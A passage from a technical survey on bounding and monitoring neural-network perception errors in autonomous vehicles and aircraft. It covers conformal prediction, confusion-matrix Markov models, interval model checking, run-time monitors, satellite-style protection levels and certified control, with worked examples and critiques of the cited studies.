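On Mountain Car, the total size of the sets fell by 21%, and the widest set was 0.115, compared with 0.177 for the time-based method. The time-based method did better than in the February paper because Geng, Waite and colleagues gave it more data for choosing its weights, so part of the earlier advantage came from a weaker comparison. On the racing car, the sets were less than 1% smaller, and the guaranteed distance from the wall rose only from 19.8 to 21.0 cm. The state-dependent bounds covered more test runs than required, which suggests that adding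 up the risks over regions still makes them wider than necessary.

The racing-car result also shows how much time merging branches can save. Allowing 100 branches at each step instead of 300 gave the same guaranteed distance from the wall in 109 hours. Allowing 25 cut the time to 49 hours but reduced the guaranteed distance to 9 cm.

Both papers assume that the equations of motion are exact and that the calibration runs use the same controller that will operate later. The 95% is again an average, here over starting positions. In the Mountain Car data, the starting positions covered an interval 0.1 wide, but the comparisons of set size used only the middle fifth of it. If all the failures came from that fifth, a quarter of the runs starting there could violate the bounds while the overall violation rate remained 5%.

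### Where to collect more images

A controller can fail even when the perception network's average error is low. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an extreme example, in which a machine moves further from its target at every step unless the controller corrects it. The network's estimate is exact throughout the tested range except at a single point, where it returns zero. The average error over the range is zero, because a single point has no width. But if the planned path takes the machine to that point, the controller makes the wrong correction, and the machine leaves the tested range and never returns.

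Conformal prediction does not remove this problem, since a small set of bad states can fit within the permitted 5%. Dean and colleagues instead use a bound for each state x that depends on how much training data lies nearby:

error at x ≤ Lγ + σ/√N

Here N is the number of training images from states within a distance γ of x. The formula applies to an estimator that finds the training images most similar to the current one and averages their recorded states. Those images come from slightly different states, which can shift the average by up to Lγ, where L depends on how smoothly the image changes with the state. The second term is the noise in the recorded states that remains after averaging. A larger γ brings in more images but increases the first term.

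If the controller tolerates an error of ε at x, the bound is tight enough when

N > σ² / (ε − Lγ)²

The tolerable error for the vehicle approaching the wall was (d − 2)/2. The table gives the number of images needed within 10 cm of each distance if L = 1 and σ = 1 m.

| Distance to the wall | Tolerable error | Images needed within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4 m | 1 |
| 4 m | 1 m | 2 |
| 3 m | 50 cm | 7 |
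| 2.5 m | 25 cm | 45 |
| 2.3 m | 15 cm | 401 |
| 2.2 m | 10 cm | No number is enough |

An engineer who spread the images evenly along the approach would collect far too many at 10 m and too few near the wall. At 2.2 m, the first term alone uses up the whole tolerance, so the engineer has to consider a narrower range of states. With γ = 3.3 cm, about 220 images would be enough. At 2 m the tolerable error is zero, which no amount of data can achieve.

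The formula is more useful for planning data collection than for certifying a neural network. Dean and colleagues derive it for the averaging estimator, and it holds with high probability at one fixed state at a time. They describe extending it to a whole region as nontrivial. Their Segway experiment used a different kind of regression and an even grid of images, so it did not test the uneven sampling implied by the formula.

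Dean and Recht, again using an averaging estimator, prove a bound that holds across a whole region if the machine collects its training data at points spread evenly over a slightly larger one. The extra control cost due to perception error then shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(p+4)), where T is the number of samples and p is the number of state variables that affect the image. Halving that cost takes 32 times as much data when p is 1, and 1,024 times as much when p is 6, as it is for a camera's full position and orientation.

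### When conditions change after calibration

If the vehicle meets conditions that were absent from the calibration data, exchangeability fails and the 95% guarantee no longer applies. Suppose 10% of the images in service show fog and the calibration set contains no foggy images. The bound may fail on every foggy image, however many clear-day images are used for calibration, so the guaranteed coverage is only 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%.

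A change in conditions between training and calibration does less harm than a change after calibration. Waite and colleagues trained their network on sharp images with varied contrast, then blurred the images in both the calibration and the test runs. The bounds grew to match the network's poorer performance and remained valid. The experiment shows that an engineer can calibrate an existing network for new conditions, but it doesn't test a change after calibration. Waite and colleagues leave the transfer from simulation to a real machine, and from one controller to another, for future work.

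Some variants of conformal prediction tolerate a change after calibration, but each replaces exchangeability with another assumption. A robust variant assumes a limit on the size of the change. For example, if at most 3% of new images come from unknown conditions, the bound has to cover the errors on 0.95/0.97, or 97.9%, of familiar images to guarantee 95% coverage overall. With 999 calibration errors, the engineer takes the 980th smallest instead of the 950th. This makes the bound about 18% wider if the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and wider still if large errors are more common than that. If more than 5% of images could come from unknown conditions, no finite bound can guarantee 95% coverage. The limit is a judgement about the operating conditions that the calibration data cannot confirm.

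A weighted variant assumes that the engineer knows how the mix of conditions has changed, and that the errors within each condition have stayed the same. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration images were taken at dusk, but half the images in service are. Each dusk image then counts 5 times and each daytime image 0.56 times. For a new dusk image, the 95% bound becomes the largest of the 100 errors, whereas the ordinary procedure would use the 96th smallest. The 10 dusk images now carry half the weight, so the bound depends more on chance. Weighting cannot help with fog if the calibration set contains no foggy images.

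Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the bound as errors occur, without making assumptions about the change. A common rule lowers the permitted failure rate after each miss and raises it slightly after each success. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the rate by 0.95 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.05. After six misses in a row, the permitted rate falls below zero and the bound becomes infinite, which leaves the controller with no usable estimate. The method guarantees only the long-run share of misses, so several can still occur close together when the vehicle drives into fog.

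The method also requires the true error to be available soon after each step. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) combines the method with barrier functions for a machine whose motion is subject to unknown noise. The controller can measure the error by comparing the predicted motion with the observed motion. A vehicle that relies on its camera to locate itself cannot measure its error this way unless a better instrument later supplies the true position.

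## Handling missed and misclassified objects with probabilistic models

A bound on distance error does not cover a missed pedestrian or a misclassified stop sign, because these errors have no size. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists an undetected object as a separate type of failure. A controller cannot keep a margin for a pedestrian that the detector missed, and every detector misses some pedestrians, so a proof that relies on the detector cannot rule out a collision. Engineers can instead calculate the probability that the detector's mistakes lead to a collision.

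### From a confusion matrix to a probability

The calculation starts from a confusion matrix, a table that developers already use to evaluate classifiers. For each true class, it gives the share of cases in which the network chooses each label. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use this illustrative matrix for a network that looks at the pavement beside a road:

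| Network's label | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

This network recognises a pedestrian in two frames out of three. Suppose a car with this network is 4 cells from a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting, and is moving towards it at 2 cells per step. At each step, the controller lowers the speed by 1 if the network recognises the pedestrian and otherwise keeps it the same, and then the car moves. Once the car has stopped, it waits. With a perfect network, it would stop 3 cells before the crossing.

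Since the controller's response to each label is known, the matrix gives the probability of every move. From the start, the car is at 3 cells and speed 1 after one step with probability 2/3, and at 2 cells and speed 2 with probability 1/3. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The probability p(s) of driving onto the crossing from state s satisfies

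p(s) = sum over next states s′ of P(s, s′) p(s′)

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. On the crossing p is 1, and for a stopped car it is 0. Working backwards from the crossing gives the other values:

| Cells left | Speed | Probability of driving onto the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/27 |
| 2 | 2 | 5/9 |
| 4 | 2 | 17/81 |

For example, when the car is 2 cells away at speed 2, it drives onto the crossing if the network misses the pedestrian now (probability 1/3), or if the network reports the pedestrian now but misses them at the next step (2/3 × 1/3). From the starting state, the probability that the car drives onto the crossing is 17/81, or 21%. That probability would be 0.5% if the network missed only 5% of pedestrians.

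A probabilistic model checker is a program that does this calculation for models with up to billions of states. Badithela and colleagues used one called Storm for a car on a road of 65 cells, with speeds of up to 10 cells per step. The car has to stop just before the crossing if a pedestrian is there and must not stop otherwise. At an initial speed of 10, it can stop in time only if it slows down at every one of ten steps. Its controller slows down for pedestrians and for other objects, but makes the final stop only for a pedestrian, so the probability of success is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or 8.9%. (The paper gives this product as 0.895, which is a slip in the decimal place.)

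They also varied the balance between missed pedestrians and false alarms. A network that missed fewer pedestrians made the car stop for them more reliably, but also made it stop more often when no pedestrian was there, so no setting was best for both requirements. A developer who tunes the network separately from the rest of the car would not see how much each kind of mistake affects the car's ability to meet them.

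### Matrices that fit the decision

A single confusion matrix averages over all distances, but detectors usually find near objects more easily than far ones. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) build a separate matrix for each range of distances. They apply the method to the YOLOv3 object detector and nuScenes, a public collection of labelled street scenes.

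Using separate matrices can raise or lower the computed probability of driving onto the crossing. In the example above, suppose the miss rate is 1/2 at 4 cells, 1/3 at 3 and 2 cells, and 1/6 at 1 cell, which still averages 1/3. For a car already at speed 1 when it is 3 cells away, the probability falls from 3.7% to 1.9%, because a miss is now less likely at 1 cell, the car's last chance to stop. For the car that starts at 4 cells and speed 2, the probability rises from 21% to 23%, because that car depends on early detection, which is now less likely.

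The other change is that the matrix counts frames instead of people. Badithela and colleagues label each frame with the statements that matter to the planner, such as "there is a pedestrian between 10 and 20 m away". If five people are waiting at a crossing, the car has to stop whether the detector finds one of them or all five. With a miss rate of 10% per person and independent misses, the detector overlooks at least one of the five in 41% of frames, but detecting any one of them is enough for the car to stop. Counting frames also avoids the assumption that misses are independent. With an ordinary matrix, which counts people one at a time, the probability of missing all five has to be calculated by multiplying five miss rates, which gives 1 in 100,000. The detector may well miss people together when they stand in the same shadow, and a matrix that counts frames records how often this happens.

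Badithela and colleagues report that both changes made the analysis less pessimistic for their car and pedestrian. They assume the scene does not change and the car locates objects perfectly. They also leave out detections that match no labelled object, so the matrices do not include how often the detector reports a pedestrian at an empty crossing.

### The taxiing aircraft

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied the method to a real network, the 24-layer version of Boeing's TaxiNet. Its estimates of position and heading are numbers rather than classes, so the team sorted them into five position bands and three heading bands that a confusion matrix could describe. The model then replaces the camera and the network with a component whose size depends only on the number of bands.

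The network classified the heading correctly in 96% of the labelled images in which the aircraft pointed left, but in only 52% of those in which it pointed right. It never classified an aircraft on the far left of the taxiway as being on the right-hand side, or one on the far right as being on the left-hand side.

The team also added a run-time guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They extracted rules describing which values in the network's last few layers tend to accompany errors of more than 1 m or 5°. If an image triggers a rule, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82% of the images.

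The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and the limits are again 8 m and 35°. The last two rows of this table cover a run of three steering decisions and follow from the published matrices and model code.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the correct position band | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Images in the correct heading band | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Probability of leaving the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
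| Probability of exceeding the heading limit | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard improves accuracy by only a few percentage points but halves the probability of failure, because a failure requires several errors in a row. Nearly all failures begin when the aircraft is pointing straight ahead and the network misclassifies it as pointing left, which happens in 30% of such images. The controller then usually steers right, and the network is least reliable when the aircraft points right. Developers can use this sequence to choose which images to add to the training set.

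A run of three decisions is very short, and the probability of failure grows with each additional decision. The model checker PRISM analyzed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. But the probabilities in the matrix are estimates from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the final result at levels from 95% to 99%. The intervals were narrower with the guard than without it, but FACT could not analyze runs longer than three decisions within two hours.

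The intervals leave out every confusion the team did not observe. The matrix records no far-left aircraft perceived as being on the right, but it includes only 398 images of far-left aircraft, so the data rule out only rates of this error above about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. The effect on three decisions is probably small, but a safety analysis is meant to find rare confusions like this one.

### Intervals in place of single probabilities

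An interval Markov decision process builds uncertainty into the model by giving each transition a range of possible probabilities. The model checker then computes the outcome for the worst values in those ranges. The model can also include choices with no assigned probability, such as the car's exact position within a cell, and the model checker uses the worst case for these too.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies such a model to automatic emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and must stop at least 5 m away. When the detector reports the obstacle, the controller brakes lightly, fully or not at all, depending on the distance and speed. When the detector reports nothing, the car does not brake.

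The method divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and measures the share of images in each bin in which the detector finds the obstacle. It then widens that figure into an interval in two steps. The first step accounts for limited data with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence, however few images there are. If the detector finds the obstacle in all 100 images from a bin, the 95% interval includes miss rates up to 3.6%. For the intervals of 20 bins to all be correct at once with 95% confidence, each needs a confidence of 99.75%, and the same bin's interval then includes miss rates up to 6.5%.

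The second widening allows for probabilities that change within a bin. In one of the team's tests, the probability of detection falls from 62% at 30 m to 38% at 40 m. A single bin covering that range would average near 50%, but the detector does worse than that on a car at the far end. The team fits a smooth curve to all the data, measures how much it rises or falls across the bin, and extends the interval by that amount in both directions. Narrower bins need less of this widening, but they contain fewer images and so need more of the first.

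The theorem states that the true probability of stopping safely lies within the computed range with a chosen confidence. It assumes that the model of the car and controller covers everything they can do, and that the fitted curve changes at least as much across each bin as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues found that the second assumption largely held in their tests, but they did not prove it.

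They tested the method in the CARLA simulator with YOLO11 as the detector and a parked red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure the detection rates, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, which gave 181,000 images. They then tested the braking system in 500 runs, each starting 50 m from the Prius at 20 m/s, and the car crashed in 330 of them. The true crash rate is therefore between 62% and 70%, with 95% confidence.

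The computed range contained the true rate for every bin width the team tried. The range from a model with single measured probabilities, the approach of Badithela and colleagues, never contained it. A model with only the first widening was correct for narrow bins but not for wide ones. However, the full model's range becomes very wide as the bins widen, and the team leaves narrowing it for future work.

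The Clopper–Pearson interval also treats every image as an independent trial. Each drive supplied about 360 images, or eight or nine for every 5 m of road, and consecutive images of the same parked car are nearly alike. If all the images from one drive in one bin gave the same result, the effective sample would be 500 drives instead of more than 4,000 images, and the interval would have to be about three times as wide. Even so, the method's range was wide enough in this test.

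### Carrying the probability over to new conditions

A confusion matrix estimated from clear-day data gives error rates only for clear days. The 2025 paper *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* uses a similar interval model, and its guarantee has three numbers. The intervals contain the true error probabilities for the original conditions with confidence 1 − α. If they do, the machine succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. Given data from new conditions, the probability that the error probabilities there also lie within the intervals is 1 − γ. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the true error probabilities, but they lower the success probability that the model checker can prove.

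The team tested this on Mountain Car, with random noise added to the images. They divided the states into 1,008 tiles and collected 100 position estimates in each. From two starting states, the car provably reaches the top within 200 steps with at least 99.91% probability. But in both states the car is already most of the way up the final slope and moving at or near its top speed, so it needs only a few more steps. The hard part is building up speed in the valley, and the paper gives no such bound for a car that starts there.

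The other test shows more clearly how loose the bounds can be. A simulated agent has to reach a target whose position it can only estimate. The proved probability of success was between 69% and 84%, depending on the starting point, while the agent succeeded in every run the team observed under these conditions. The bound also depends heavily on the size of the tiles:

| Tile width | Proved probability of success |
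|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6% |
| 0.8 | 6.7% |
| 0.75 | 69.5% |
| 0.5 | 99.98% |

All four lower bounds may be correct, since even a system that always succeeds satisfies a lower bound of 3.6%. But an engineer who stopped at the first or second row would discard a good system. The last row is hard to reconcile with the range of 69% to 84%, which the team obtained with tiles of the same width.

To test the third number, the team shifted the estimates by a constant error. The fit was between 65% and 78% in four sets of data from the original conditions, and zero in all ten shifted sets. But the shifts were large enough to cut the success rate to 51% or less. The team left out smaller shifts because it could not establish whether they lay outside the model. The reported fit is also the median over all tiles, so up to half the tiles can have a worse fit, while the theorem requires the intervals to hold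 in every tile the machine may visit.

### Misses that persist from frame to frame

All these models treat each frame as a new draw, so in the car example a miss at one step does not make a miss at the next step more likely. For a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians, the probability of ten misses in a row is then 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. But a detector that overlooks a pedestrian because of a dark coat against a dark hedge will probably overlook the same pedestrian a fifteenth of a second later. If the detector misses the same 5% of pedestrians in every frame and always detects the rest, the probability of ten misses in a row is 1 in 20.

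Both detectors have the same confusion matrix, so an engineer needs sequences of frames to tell them apart. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates missed vehicles with a Markov chain that has two states, detected and missed, and in which a miss can last for several frames. The table shows what such a chain produces when the overall miss rate is 5%.

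| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 150 |
| 95% | 1 in 32 |
| 100% | 1 in 20 |

To account for dependence between misses, a safety model only has to include in its state whether the detector missed the object in the last frame. For the car that starts 4 cells from the crossing, a 5% miss rate gave a 0.5% probability of failure with independent misses. If a miss follows a miss 80% of the time, the probability rises to 4.7%, close to the 5% for fully correlated misses.

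Most of the published analyses leave out such a memory. Badithela and colleagues draw a new label at each step. In Cleaveland and colleagues' model, the detection probability depends only on the car's current position, and the 2025 unified method draws new environmental noise at every step. For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and call relaxing this assumption a challenging but important task. The assumption matters most for the guard. If each new picture fails the check independently with probability 17.9%, the system aborts about 3 times in 100 million. But a picture taken a moment later shows the same taxiway in the same light. If new pictures always failed whenever the first one did, the system would abort on 17.9% of its readings. Aborting may be safe for an aircraft on the ground, but a system that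 aborted that often would be useless.

Bad weather makes misses in different frames correlated, even if they are independent within each kind of weather. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 41% in fog, and one drive in ten is foggy. The overall miss rate is again 5%, but the probability of ten misses in a row is about 1 in 75,000, more than 100 million times what it would be if the miss rate were 5% in all weather. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception components, defines hazards as sequences of misperceptions, such as repeated errors in locating an oncoming car that lead to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn. It then uses a separate formula for each condition, such as rain, to relate the error rate per frame to the probability of the sequence, though each formula still needs to be justified with data.

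Interval models can also account for persistent misses. The model checker can use a different miss rate from the interval at every step, so its result also covers misses that depend on earlier ones, as long as the miss rate stays within the interval whatever happened before. If 80% of misses are followed by another miss, the interval must include 80%. The result is then sound but very pessimistic, because the model checker can use the 80% rate even in the first frame.

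The most direct way to handle dependence between frames is to count whole approaches to a pedestrian instead of individual frames, much as conformal prediction can score whole drives. If the detector misses the pedestrian for ten frames in a row, the approach counts as one failure, whatever made the misses coincide. This method needs no assumption about the form of that dependence, but it needs far more data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches fail, a tester needs about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure.

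## Checking during operation that the bound still holds

An error bound that held in every test can still fail in service. The error cannot be measured directly there because the true state is unknown, so a run-time monitor, a program that checks for signs of failure while the vehicle operates, has to rely on indirect evidence.

### Comparing estimates with each other

Suppose a camera measures the distance to a wall to within 1 m and a radar measures it to within 0.5 m. If both bounds hold, the two estimates differ by at most 1.5 m. If they differ by more, at least one bound has failed, though the comparison doesn't show which one. A difference of 1.5 m or less doesn't prove that both bounds hold, because both estimates may be wrong in the same direction.

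*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies this idea to lists of objects. Several different AI models process the scene separately, and an object in the zone that matters for safety reaches the rest of the software only if a majority of the models confirm it. If three models each miss 5% of pedestrians independently, two or more of them miss the same pedestrian in only 0.7% of cases. In fog, though, they are likely to miss the same people. The vote can also remove a correct detection if only one model finds the pedestrian. The system raises a flag when the models disagree by more than a set tolerance, and it has a degraded mode with a lower top speed.

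A monitor can also compare each estimate with a value predicted from the previous estimate and the vehicle's speed. At 3 m/s and 15 frames per second, a vehicle comes 20 cm closer to the wall between frames. If the error bound is 1 m and the speed is accurate, an estimate more than 2 m from the predicted value proves that the bound failed in at least one of the two frames. This check catches sudden errors but misses a network that always overestimates the distance by 3 m, because its estimates still fall by 20 cm per frame. In the earlier example, an error of that kind made the vehicle hit the wall.

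Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a consistency monitor on a pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. Their rule requires the detector to keep reporting any pedestrian within 30 m, with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed the requirement in 31, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of those. In one run, a low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian close to the car had disappeared from the detector's output without leaving the area.

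The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per run. Because the test included only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be as low as 79%. Yang and Wang defined failure by the same requirement that the monitor enforces, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of error.

In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose another rule that forbids labelling a true pedestrian as a statue. Engineers can check that rule in simulation, but a monitor on the road cannot, because checking it requires knowing what the object really is. A consistency check also has nothing to compare if the detector never found the pedestrian.

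### Unfamiliar inputs and the network's own confidence

Other monitors check the network itself for signs of trouble. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) compares several of them on CenterPoint, a network that detects objects in lidar scans. The test set contained 6,019 frames from real drives, recorded twice a second. In 918 of them, CenterPoint missed at least one road user in a corridor 11 m wide and 50 m long in front of the car.

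One monitor uses the detector's highest confidence score. Another measures how far the network's internal values are from those on familiar, error-free frames. The monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues propose is a small network trained to recognise internal values that accompany a miss, either in one frame or over four frames in a row. The ranking score in the table is the probability that the monitor rates a frame with a miss as more suspicious than a frame without one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

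| Monitor | Ranking score | False alarms when it catches 95% of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% of error-free frames |
| Distance from familiar frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

At that setting, even the best monitor would raise more than one false alarm per second. If it had to catch only half of the misses, it would still flag 23.9% of error-free frames. Yatbaz and colleagues describe it as a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

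Confidence did worse than chance, probably because misses are more common in crowded scenes, where at least one object usually gets a high score. A missed object may have no score. Some networks attach an uncertainty to each output, but *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) warns that this uncertainty is trustworthy only on data to which the network generalises well. In unfamiliar conditions, where a monitor is most useful, both the estimate and its uncertainty may be wrong.

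Many missed objects do not call for an alarm. A car at 15 m/s that overlooks a stationary vehicle 100 m ahead could still avoid it by braking at 1.1 m/s², but if the vehicle were 20 m ahead, the car would need to brake at 5.6 m/s². Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score missed objects by the braking they would demand and phantom objects by the speed the car would lose. On two public collections of street scenes, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their criticality thresholds. The scoring requires knowing where the objects really are, so engineers can use it to design and test a monitor but not to run one.

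### Leaving the declared conditions

A vehicle can also check whether it is still inside the operating conditions for which the bound was established. Some conditions are easy to measure without the perception module. The vehicle can calculate the sun's angle from the time and its own position, and it can use time stamps on the images to detect the camera delay that invalidated the inverse contract of Sun and colleagues. Fog is harder to measure, and if a second network has to recognise it from the camera image, that network's error rate must also be known.

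The check must also test conditions together when the permitted region depends on their combination, as it does for sun angle and brightness in the landing study by Li, Yang and colleagues. A condition that nobody thought to list, such as a dirty lens, does not trigger an alarm.

### Protection levels in satellite navigation

Aviation already has a system for bounding position error during operation. The Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) corrects GPS signals over North America so that aircraft can use them to approach a runway. Ground stations at surveyed positions measure the errors in the satellite signals, and WAAS broadcasts corrections along with bounds on the remaining errors. Each aircraft's receiver uses these to compute a protection level, a distance that its position error should not exceed except with a very small, stated probability.

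The receiver compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error the procedure allows. For approaches in which the pilot may descend to 200 feet before seeing the runway, the limits are 40 m horizontally and 35 m vertically, according to the FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026). The service is unavailable whenever a protection level exceeds its limit, even if the position is accurate.

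WAAS must keep the probability of hazardously misleading information below 1 in 10 million per approach. Such an event occurs when the position error exceeds the protection level and WAAS does not correct this within 6.2 seconds. The FAA has recorded no such events since the service opened to the public in August 2000.

The margins behind this record are large. At sites in the contiguous United States in late 2025, the 95th percentile of the vertical error was below 1.7 m, while the 99th percentile of the vertical protection level was between 20 and 31 m, depending on the site. Even at Puerto Vallarta, which had the smallest margin, the protection level was almost three times the largest horizontal error. GPS World attributes margins this large to the rule that the requirement must hold in the worst foreseeable circumstances, not just on average.

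The system also withdraws service when its error limits grow too large. On 18 October 2025, a magnetic disturbance upset the ionosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that delays satellite signals. WAAS raised its error limits, which pushed protection levels past the alert limits. This greatly reduced coverage for 200-foot approaches over the contiguous United States for about four hours. Most sites there still had the service for more than 99% of the quarter.

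### Protection levels for a camera

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin et al., 2026) adapts the method to an aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network locates the four corners of the runway in the image and estimates the uncertainty of each. A solver then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners. The corners give eight coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in position and orientation, which makes a consistency check possible. If no position and orientation fit all four corners well, at least one corner is probably wrong.

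Some faults pass this check, and the protection level has to allow for them:

protection level = g λ + k σ

The first term covers a fault that the check has missed. In this term, λ is the largest inconsistency that such a fault can plausibly cause without triggering an alarm, and g is the position error per unit of inconsistency for the most damaging fault. The second term covers ordinary noise, where σ is the uncertainty of the estimate and k follows from the permitted risk.

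In a simulation with one pixel of noise, a runway 3 km long and a permitted risk of 1 in 100,000, the protection level along the runway was more than 700 m at a distance of 2 km. It was this large because, in an image from a camera facing the runway, being further away looks almost the same as being tilted slightly. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the protection level fell to under 140 m along the runway, about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height. Using more points also reduced the protection level along the runway, from over 400 m with 4 points to under 26 m with 30 at a distance of 1 km.

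These figures depend on how often the network misplaces a corner. Satellite fault rates are known from decades of monitoring. Bruvik and colleagues have no such record for a neural network, so they assume a rate of 1 in 10,000 per corner. With four corners, the check can handle only one fault at a time. At the assumed rate, the probability of two simultaneous faults is about 6 in 100 million, a negligible part of the permitted risk. If the true rate were 1 in 100, that probability would be 6 in 10,000, or 60 times the permitted risk, and no protection level could meet the requirement.

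The calculation also assumes that corners fail independently, but a misidentified runway edge, one of the faults Bruvik and colleagues describe, would move two corners together. If the network misidentified a parallel taxiway as the runway, all four corners could fit a wrong position almost perfectly, leaving no inconsistency to detect. Satellites can share faults too, but WAAS can check their signals against ground stations at known positions, and a camera on an aircraft has no equivalent.

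### Correcting the estimate

A monitor that detects a doubtful estimate can raise an alarm, or the software can act on a more cautious estimate. Miao and colleagues take the second approach for a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. They trained a network on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states to take an estimate and return a set of states that could have produced it. The software picks the riskiest state in the set, such as the one with the smallest gap to the car ahead, and passes it to the controller.

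If the set contains the true state, and a command that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others, the car provably stays safe. The second assumption is reasonable for the gap, since braking that is enough for a short gap is also enough for a longer one. It is less reliable for the position in the lane, because a command that steers away from the left edge is wrong for a car near the right edge. The set must therefore not be too wide.

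The team simulated 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With the true state as input, the car was safe in all of them. With the camera networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, or 73%. These corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with the true state, so the car was not safe merely because it drove very slowly.

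In the 12 scenarios that still failed, the true state was at some point outside the learned set, and the controller then responded to possibilities that did not include it. On separate test data, the set contained the true state for 91.2% of estimates, so the theorem did not cover about one in 11. The 33 recoveries are therefore better treated as test results than as cases proved by the theorem.

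The controller also mattered. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with the steering method called pure pursuit and none with the simplest of the three methods, although all three used the same camera networks and learned sets. Seven of the 12 failures were on the road that curved left.

### Certified control

*Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, starts from the dilemma that a monitor inherits the main perception module's errors if it relies on that module, but makes more mistakes if it uses its own simple perception, which is easier to verify. In snow, for instance, a simple program that reads raw lidar data either brakes for snowflakes or ignores so many reflections that it may overlook a motorcycle.

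Their solution requires the main system to support each proposed action with a certificate, a selection of sensor data showing that the action is safe. A small separate program checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the main system can choose which measurements to submit but cannot alter them. This works because finding good evidence is often much harder than checking it.

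To drive straight ahead, the main system submits a certificate made up of lidar points from beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The checker confirms that the points span the lane and that no horizontal gap between them is too wide. The main system may leave out reflections from snow. If it mistakes a fallen branch for snow and omits those points, it leaves a gap and the checker rejects the certificate. Chow and colleagues tested both cases on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The lidar checker has 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that prepares the certificate.

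No error bound on a neural network enters this argument. The checker relies instead on the accuracy of the lidar, which engineers can test as they would a speedometer. Several other things remain on trust:

- The sensors, the brakes, the steering and the low-level controller have to work.
- The permitted gap has to be small enough. With the setting that Chow and colleagues used, the check rules out obstacles at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance from 70 mph, which covers a car but not a motorcycle.
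- The lidar has to be able to see the obstacle. A horizontal barrier at a car park can fall between two rows of its beams.
- The evidence has to be sufficient for the action. A clear lane now does not exclude a car that is about to cross it.

Lane markings are harder to certify, because they are a convention and not a physical obstruction. The checker tests whether the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. It caught several errors in recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but also rejected markings that were faded or hidden by queuing cars. A further check uses lidar to confirm that the lines lie on the ground, so that sunlight on a concrete barrier is not mistaken for a lane line. The checker has to rely on the main system's calculation of where the ground is, without evidence that it is correct.

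### Time and distance for the fallback

An alarm improves safety only if the vehicle responds to it. Yang and Wang distinguish three responses: stopping, switching to a backup system, and continuing more cautiously, for example at lower speed. According to Chow and colleagues, the Boeing 777 runs a second, simpler flight controller as a backup, based on the control laws of the older 747.

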